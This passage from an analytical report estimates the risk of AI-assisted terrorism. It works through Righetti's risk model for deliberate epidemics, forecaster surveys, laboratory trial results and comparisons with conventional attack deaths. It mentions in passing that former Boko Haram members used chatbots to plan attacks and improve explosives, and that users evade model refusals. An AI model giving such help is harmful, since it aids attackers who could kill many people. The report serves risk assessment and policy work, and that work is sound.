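Researchers differ on how large the effect on conventional attacks will be. In their CSIS brief, Byman and Subrahmanian expect it to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Broekaert and Clarke think tools that make planning easier are especially useful to al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, because both are highly decentralized and inspire many attackers who have no direct connection to them. These views are compatible, because a small improvement for each attacker could add up to many deaths if hundreds of people benefited.

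An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat conventional threats as about equal in importance to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and hire experts in terrorism. It warns that a major AI-assisted attack could lead to heavy-handed regulation. Anthropic has moved in this direction by adding filters for high-yield explosives and weapons development. The case against equal importance is that even a very effective bomb has a limited number of victims, while a contagious pathogen may have no such limit. A company could therefore reasonably spend more on preventing biological attacks, even though all the known attacks have been conventional.

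### What these records leave out

A company can see only its own users. Anthropic's report covers people who used Claude, some of whom could turn to more permissive models from other companies when Claude refused. Nobody keeps a central record of what people ask open-weight models on their own computers. A careful attacker would prefer these private conversations, so company reports probably overrepresent careless users and people who need the strongest models.

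A ban is also weak evidence of a user's intent. Anthropic banned the users in both toxin cases for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. A cancer researcher in the same country could have lost an account for the same reason. Counting every banned biologist as a potential attacker would greatly exaggerate the number of people seeking biological weapons.

Attackers with a good cover story may never lose their accounts, and Anthropic points out that users who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated. The number of bans could therefore be far higher or far lower than the number of dangerous people.

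Police records have a different bias. After an explosion, investigators search the attacker's phone and find any conversations with a chatbot. Someone who asks about biology and gives up leaves no crime scene to prompt such a search. Even if equal numbers of people asked AI about bombs and biological weapons, those who asked about bombs would appear in the records much more often.

No biological attack with AI help is publicly known. Like the 35 years without a terrorist epidemic, this is weak evidence, because such attacks are rare. If AI had doubled the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack from 2 to 4 percent, the chance of seeing none in two years would have fallen only from 96 to 92 percent.

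The small number of recorded attempts is somewhat more informative, because attempts are more common than successes. If AI had led hundreds of extremists to work on biological weapons, police would probably have caught some of them, and a few of those cases would have become public. A handful of people could much more plausibly have tried without anyone noticing.

### Predictions about the first major attack

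The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October 2026, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack with AI help may occur. It also describes two hypothetical scenarios and examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. Juelich is one of its authors, so the paper and the Boko Haram study are not fully independent assessments of the danger.

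Written predictions are useful because they make it harder for people to claim afterward that an attack was what they had expected. But predictions about how the first major attack will happen are difficult to test until there is one. That attack could also be a cyberattack, which would reveal little about whether AI helps people make biological weapons.

If a biological attack occurred, the attacker's background would be one of the most important facts to establish. If a novice had produced a contagious agent with a model's help, that would be strong evidence against the view that untrained people can't do so because they lack tacit knowledge. The same attack by an experienced virologist wouldn't test that view, and investigators would have to work out whether the model had supplied anything the virologist didn't already know.

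## How do expected deaths from AI-assisted biological attacks compare with conventional ones?

No known biological attack has involved AI help, so any estimate of expected deaths from such attacks relies heavily on judgment. The most detailed published estimate comes from Righetti's risk model, which covers epidemics caused deliberately by one person or a group of up to five. The model gives about 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI help, and 14,000 if AI became much more useful in the laboratory than any trial has yet found. Terrorism of all kinds killed 5,582 people worldwide in 2025, which is more than the first figure and less than the second, but the uncertainty is large enough to reverse either comparison.

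### Six quantities multiplied together

Righetti starts with the number of people who have a given level of education and enough money. The next two quantities are the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory, and the share of those who could also overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, such as detection by the police. The fourth is how many would spend at least a month seriously trying in a given year. The last two are the chance that an attack causes an epidemic (more than 10,000 deaths) and the average number of deaths if it does.

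The evidence for these quantities varies in quality. Righetti estimates the number of people by scaling up American data on degrees and wealth to the whole world, and bases the number of deaths on natural epidemics. The estimate of a 20 percent chance of causing an epidemic relies heavily on private conversations with experts, and Righetti leaves out some of the reasoning because it is sensitive. The attempt rate is the hardest to estimate, because very few people are known to have tried.

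In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the world without AI help and the second is for Righetti's AI scenario. If a cell has only one figure, it applies to both.

| Quantity | Biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
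| Success outside the laboratory | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| People capable of both | 20,100 → 40,200 | 66,000 → 726,000 | 66,000 → 660,000 |
| Attempts per million capable people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attempts by capable people per year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0020 → 0.0436 | 0.0007 → 0.0132 |

Without AI help, the last row adds up to 0.0087 attempts a year, or one every 115 years. If one in five attempts causes an epidemic, the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.17 percent. At an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that gives about 4,300 expected deaths a year. In the AI scenario, capable people make 0.069 attempts a year, or one about every 15 years, which raises the annual chance of an epidemic to 1.4 percent and expected deaths to about 34,000 a year.

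Righetti labels the third row of the summary table as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but the numbers are success rates. Righetti writes that biologists with doctorates are more likely than the others to overcome these obstacles, and multiplies by nearly the same percentages to count the people who succeed.

### Why are the published figures lower?

Righetti's published results are 0.15 percent a year without AI help and 1.05 percent with it. They differ from the results of multiplying the best guesses partly because the report is inconsistent. Other tables in it put success outside the laboratory at 26 percent for the two less-trained groups, and using that figure in the multiplication gives 0.16 and 1.14 percent. The remaining difference probably arises because Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, each of which drew a value for every quantity from a range, and the middle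 result can differ from the product of the best guesses.

The gap is wider for deaths, where the published figures are 2,000 and 14,000. Righetti's 2.5 million deaths per epidemic is an average, raised by a small chance of an enormous epidemic. Righetti uses a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve, and its 90 percent range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths implies a median of only 1 million. A 0.15 percent annual chance of 1 million deaths gives 1,500 expected deaths a year, close to the published 2,000.

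Expected deaths are an average, which gives more weight to the worst cases than a median does. If the simulated results also follow a lognormal curve, their average is about four times their median, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year without AI help and more than 50,000 with it. So the headline figures may be too low even if all of Righetti's assumptions are right.

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the risk model and gave their own estimates. The ranges below are 90 percent intervals.

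| Estimate | Without AI help | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, reviewers' median | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers' median | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

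The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's estimates before giving their own, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. They also disagreed more than the medians show. For several quantities, one reviewer's entire range lay above another's. The six experts' median rose from 5,000 expected deaths to 7,000 in the AI scenario, a 40 percent increase, while Righetti estimated a sevenfold increase.

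Righetti also considered a more extreme scenario, in which AI or other new technology helps people find more dangerous viruses as well. Expected deaths then rise to about 50,000 a year. All the AI scenarios assume that nobody adds further safeguards.

### How close is the AI scenario to what trials have found?

Righetti's AI scenario has two conditions. In a randomized trial, AI must raise from 1 to 11 percent the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. It must also help such graduates write attack plans that judges score at 7 out of 9 on average, on the scale RAND used in its early trial.

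No published trial has met either condition. In the Active Site laboratory trial, 5.2 percent of beginners with AI models finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without. A 95 percent interval for the difference, calculated from those results, runs from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 7. So a 10-point gain from mid-2025 models looks unlikely, even on separate tasks that were easier than the complete process in Righetti's scenario. No plan in RAND's trial scored 7, and the much larger July 2026 study found no material gain in biology.

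Newer models might do better in the laboratory. Righetti's imagined trial would also make a gain easier to show in one respect, because its comparison group could use AI models from 2023 but nothing later. The trial would therefore measure all progress since 2023, so a 10-point gain could build up over several generations of models, each adding little.

Even a trial that met the laboratory condition would justify only part of the increase in risk. If we raise the graduates' laboratory success from 1 to 11 percent and change nothing else, the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.17 to 0.57 percent. Righetti gets to 1.4 percent by also assuming that laboratory success doubles among biologists with doctorates, that it rises tenfold among people without degrees in science or engineering, and that both less-trained groups become twice as willing to try. The last assumption adds 0.57 percentage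 points, more than the trial result does.

People might well be more willing to attempt an attack if AI made it easier, but no laboratory trial can measure that. Righetti assumed that AI would not change the chance of success outside the laboratory, because its help with planning would be offset by the lower average ability of the additional people who succeeded in the laboratory.

We can also put the trial's measured result into the risk model. In a later analysis, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made beginners 1.32 times as likely to finish the core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If that ratio applied to the two less-trained groups and nothing else changed, AI would add about 420 expected deaths a year, with an interval from about 400 fewer to 1,800 more. This is a rough calculation from a trial in which only nine people finished, and it assumes AI gives no benefit to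 trained biologists, whom the trial did not include. Under Righetti's scenario, with the same point values, AI would add 30,000 expected deaths a year.

### What did a larger group of forecasters expect?

In the survey mentioned earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts and superforecasters how likely people are to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their answers could include laboratory accidents and attacks by organized groups, which Righetti's estimates leave out. The last column below multiplies the median expert's answer by 100,000 deaths, so it gives a minimum for expected deaths.

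| Condition | Annual chance, median expert | Expected deaths, at least |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written test | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% | 400 |

Righetti assumes an average of 2.5 million deaths for a slightly different group of epidemics. If that average applied here, expected deaths would be 25 times as high, at 7,500 a year with no assumption about AI's abilities and 37,500 a year if AI matched the virologists.

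Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. Read literally, the survey therefore puts the current risk at about 1.5 percent a year, which later forecasts don't support. Parry and colleagues ran their first survey after August 2025, when the o3 result was already public, and the median forecast was only 0.3 percent. It fell to 0.2 percent after forecasters saw the laboratory trial. The panels were different, but forecasters who knew what models could do on written tests seem to have found it less alarming than an earlier group had expected to.

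The two surveys agree more closely on practical skill. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that half of the beginners in a future trial finished the core tasks, the median risk was 1.3 percent, almost the same as the 1.25 percent in the table. In the first of their surveys, the middle half of individual forecasts still ranged 200-fold, from 0.005 percent to 1 percent. The 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately gave a median of 0.18 percent, which fell to 0.10 percent after they saw the result. Their accuracy is only a modest reason to trust them more, because predicting how students will do in a laboratory is a different skill from predicting epidemics.

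The median expert estimated that safeguards would remove almost 90 percent of the added risk. These safeguards include protections against getting around a model's refusals, and laws requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. But the experts were also asked to assume that frontier models stay on their developers' computers. Capable open-weight models are already public, so the 0.4 percent may be too optimistic for any ability those models have or soon will have.

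The survey is not an independent check on Righetti's results. Righetti co-wrote *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which reports the survey in full. The risk model also uses some of the survey's answers, and all five superforecasters who reviewed the model had taken part in the survey.

### A rare epidemic against frequent shootings

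Expected deaths are an average over many possible years, most of which would have no epidemic. At Righetti's figure of 1.05 percent a year, the chance of having no epidemic is 90 percent over a decade and 59 percent over 50 years. Conventional terrorism, by contrast, has killed thousands of people every year since 2007.

Insurers describe both kinds of loss in the same way. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, give the basic formula, in which the total loss X over a period t is the sum of the losses Z from each of the N events that happen in it:

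X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

The average number of deaths per year is the average number of events per year times the average number of deaths in each. An imaginary country with 200 shootings a year that kill ten people each would average 2,000 shooting deaths a year, and nearly every year would be close to that average. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people once every thousand years would have a higher average, 2,500 deaths a year, although 999 of those thousand years would have none. Over 80 years, someone living there would probably live through about 160,000 shooting deaths and no such epidemic, and could easily conclude that the epidemic was not a serious danger.

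By the same arithmetic, an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people on average would need an annual probability above about 0.22 percent, or 1 in 450, for its expected deaths to exceed the number of people terrorists killed in 2025. With an average of 1 million deaths, the threshold would be 0.56 percent. Righetti notes that averages taken from past epidemics depend heavily on a small chance of more than 100 million deaths. Leaving out such events lowers most of the averages from between 1 million and 4.5 million to between 400,000 and 1.1 million.

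Righetti's results are not directly comparable with deaths from all terrorism, however, because the risk model covers only people acting alone or in very small groups, while organized groups in countries at war caused most of the 5,582 deaths. The 57 terrorism deaths in Western countries in 2025 are a better guide to how many people lone attackers kill with guns, knives and vehicles, although they leave out lone attackers elsewhere and shootings without a political motive. The 2,000 expected deaths far exceed that figure. But an epidemic could kill people in every country, so the expected deaths should be compared with the number of people lone attackers kill worldwide, and no such count exists.

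Righetti's results also leave out biological attacks by larger groups and governments, and attacks with agents that do not spread between people, so they are closer to a minimum for biological attacks as a whole. Counting only deaths also leaves out other harm. Righetti estimates that an epidemic with 2.5 million deaths would cost the world economy about $1.4 trillion.

For AI policy, the more useful comparison is between the deaths that AI adds to each kind of attack. Righetti's scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. AI would have to more than triple the 2025 death toll from conventional terrorism to add as many, which seems very unlikely because conventional attacks are already easy to carry out. But if AI adds only the 420 biological deaths calculated from the laboratory trial, an 8 percent rise in conventional deaths would match that. Nobody has measured AI's effect on conventional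 deaths, but a rise of that size seems plausible, since former Boko Haram members have described using chatbots to plan attacks and improve explosives.

### What if ten times fewer people would try?

Expected deaths are proportional to the attempt rate. The table starts from Righetti's published medians and applies the same change to all three groups of people.

| Attempt rate | Expected deaths without AI help | Expected deaths in the AI scenario |
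|---|---|---|
| Ten times lower | 200 | 1,400 |
| Righetti's estimate | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Ten times higher | 20,000 | 140,000 |

With Righetti's attempt rate, expected deaths in the AI scenario are two and a half times the worldwide toll of terrorism in 2025. With a rate ten times lower, they are a quarter of that toll. Righetti's 90 percent range for trained biologists and for graduates runs from a tenth of the best guess to ten times the best guess, so neither of the other rows is implausible.

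The true rate may be lower. Righetti reasons that attempts to cause an epidemic might be roughly as common as known plots to assassinate an American president, and the main text puts the rate of such plots at about 0.1 per million people a year. That figure appears to be a mistake, because there have been 32 plots since the Second World War in a country that averaged about 175 million adults, or about 0.0025 per million a year. Righetti's appendix gives the lower figure. The final estimate for graduates, 0.03 per million, also draws on several other comparisons, so correcting this one might not reduce it by much.

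Another check is to apply Righetti's attempt rates to everyone in the three groups, including the many people who would fail. That gives about 2.6 serious attempts a year, or nearly 80 in 30 years. A database of plots from 1993 to 2024 records only 13 individuals who sought a biological agent other than a toxin, and few if any of them wanted to start an epidemic. Many attempts may have gone unnoticed, especially those abandoned after a month or two. Most of the 80 attempts would also be by people without scientific training, who contribute little to the risk without AI help. The comparison therefore neither supports nor refutes Righetti's rates.

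The attempt rate could also rise, and Righetti found that increases in the attempt rate and in laboratory success multiply each other's effects. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' laboratory success rises, to 10 percent, and below 33,000 if only their attempt rate rises, to one per million. If both rise to those levels, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

### The case against putting numbers on terrorism

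Many researchers distrust figures like these. Peppin and colleagues describe research on AI and biological risk as young and often speculative. Multiplying speculative estimates can produce a number that looks like a measurement. No terrorist has caused an epidemic, so nobody can check a forecast of 0.15 percent a year against experience.

Errors can also compound. If Righetti had set each of the six quantities 50 percent too high, the result would be about 11 times the correct figure. Reviewers raised this problem, and one admitted to losing track of their own views while working through the steps. Righetti also warned reviewers about the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people arrive at too low a number because they forget that success at one step makes success at the next more likely.

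Past forecasts give reason to be cautious about expert estimates of this risk. In a 2005 survey for the American senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 percent. No biological or nuclear attack with mass casualties followed. The episode fits the long history of exaggerated warnings about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction that Peter Bergen describes, although one outcome can't prove a 50 percent forecast wrong, and the al-Qaeda chlorine bombs in Iraq in 2006 and 2007 might count as a chemical attack. Righetti also points out that experts using similar methods have reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism and about laboratory accidents.

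Experts who study a danger may overestimate it because they spend so much time thinking about it, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI and epidemics are probably more worried than those who decline. Forecasters can also influence one another, and if hundreds of them have read the same few reports, their opinions are not independent.

Carpenter and colleagues argue that people can't assign a probability to an event they haven't thought of, and that AI may cause kinds of harm nobody has imagined. An estimate for one kind of attack could therefore be roughly right and still leave out most of the danger.

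### Why estimate anyway?

Carpenter and colleagues nevertheless want more estimates of this kind. Relying only on past events is also a way of forecasting, and probably a bad one for a new technology. They call this mistake the Lucretius problem. For example, an estimate based on the biological attacks of the past 35 years would put the expected deaths from a terrorist epidemic at zero.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and that a separate group, such as insurance underwriters, estimate how likely and how costly each one would be. Keeping the groups separate should make vivid stories less likely to inflate the probability estimates. The United States already does something similar for terrorism. In 2024 a federal insurance program asked companies to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. Carpenter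 and colleagues expect the process to reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because a vague catastrophe often looks less likely once someone has to explain how it would happen.

People who refuse to give numbers still have to make the same judgments. A company that releases an AI model has decided that the added danger is acceptable, and a government that spends its whole counterterrorism budget on guns and bombs has decided that epidemics matter less. Someone who says that terrorists will always prefer rifles is making a claim about the attempt rate. If they state it as a number, others can compare it with the record and with other people's estimates. The apparent mistake about presidential assassination plots was noticed only because Righetti published the calculation.

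Numbers help only if readers also see the ranges and assumptions behind them. An estimate of 14,000 deaths a year is easy to mistake for a count unless it appears with its range, 1,200 to 305,000, and its assumption that AI becomes far more useful in the laboratory than trials have found. Righetti published an interactive version of the risk model so that people who disagree can enter their own values. Righetti concludes that the danger calls for action but not overreaction, and ranks the risk without AI help well below other public health priorities.

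More laboratory trials would narrow the range for one of the six quantities. The estimate of the attempt rate will be harder to improve, because the best evidence comes from plots that the police and intelligence services stopped and never made public. Righetti suggests that government agencies with access to records of these plots may be able to reduce this uncertainty in ways that outside researchers can't.
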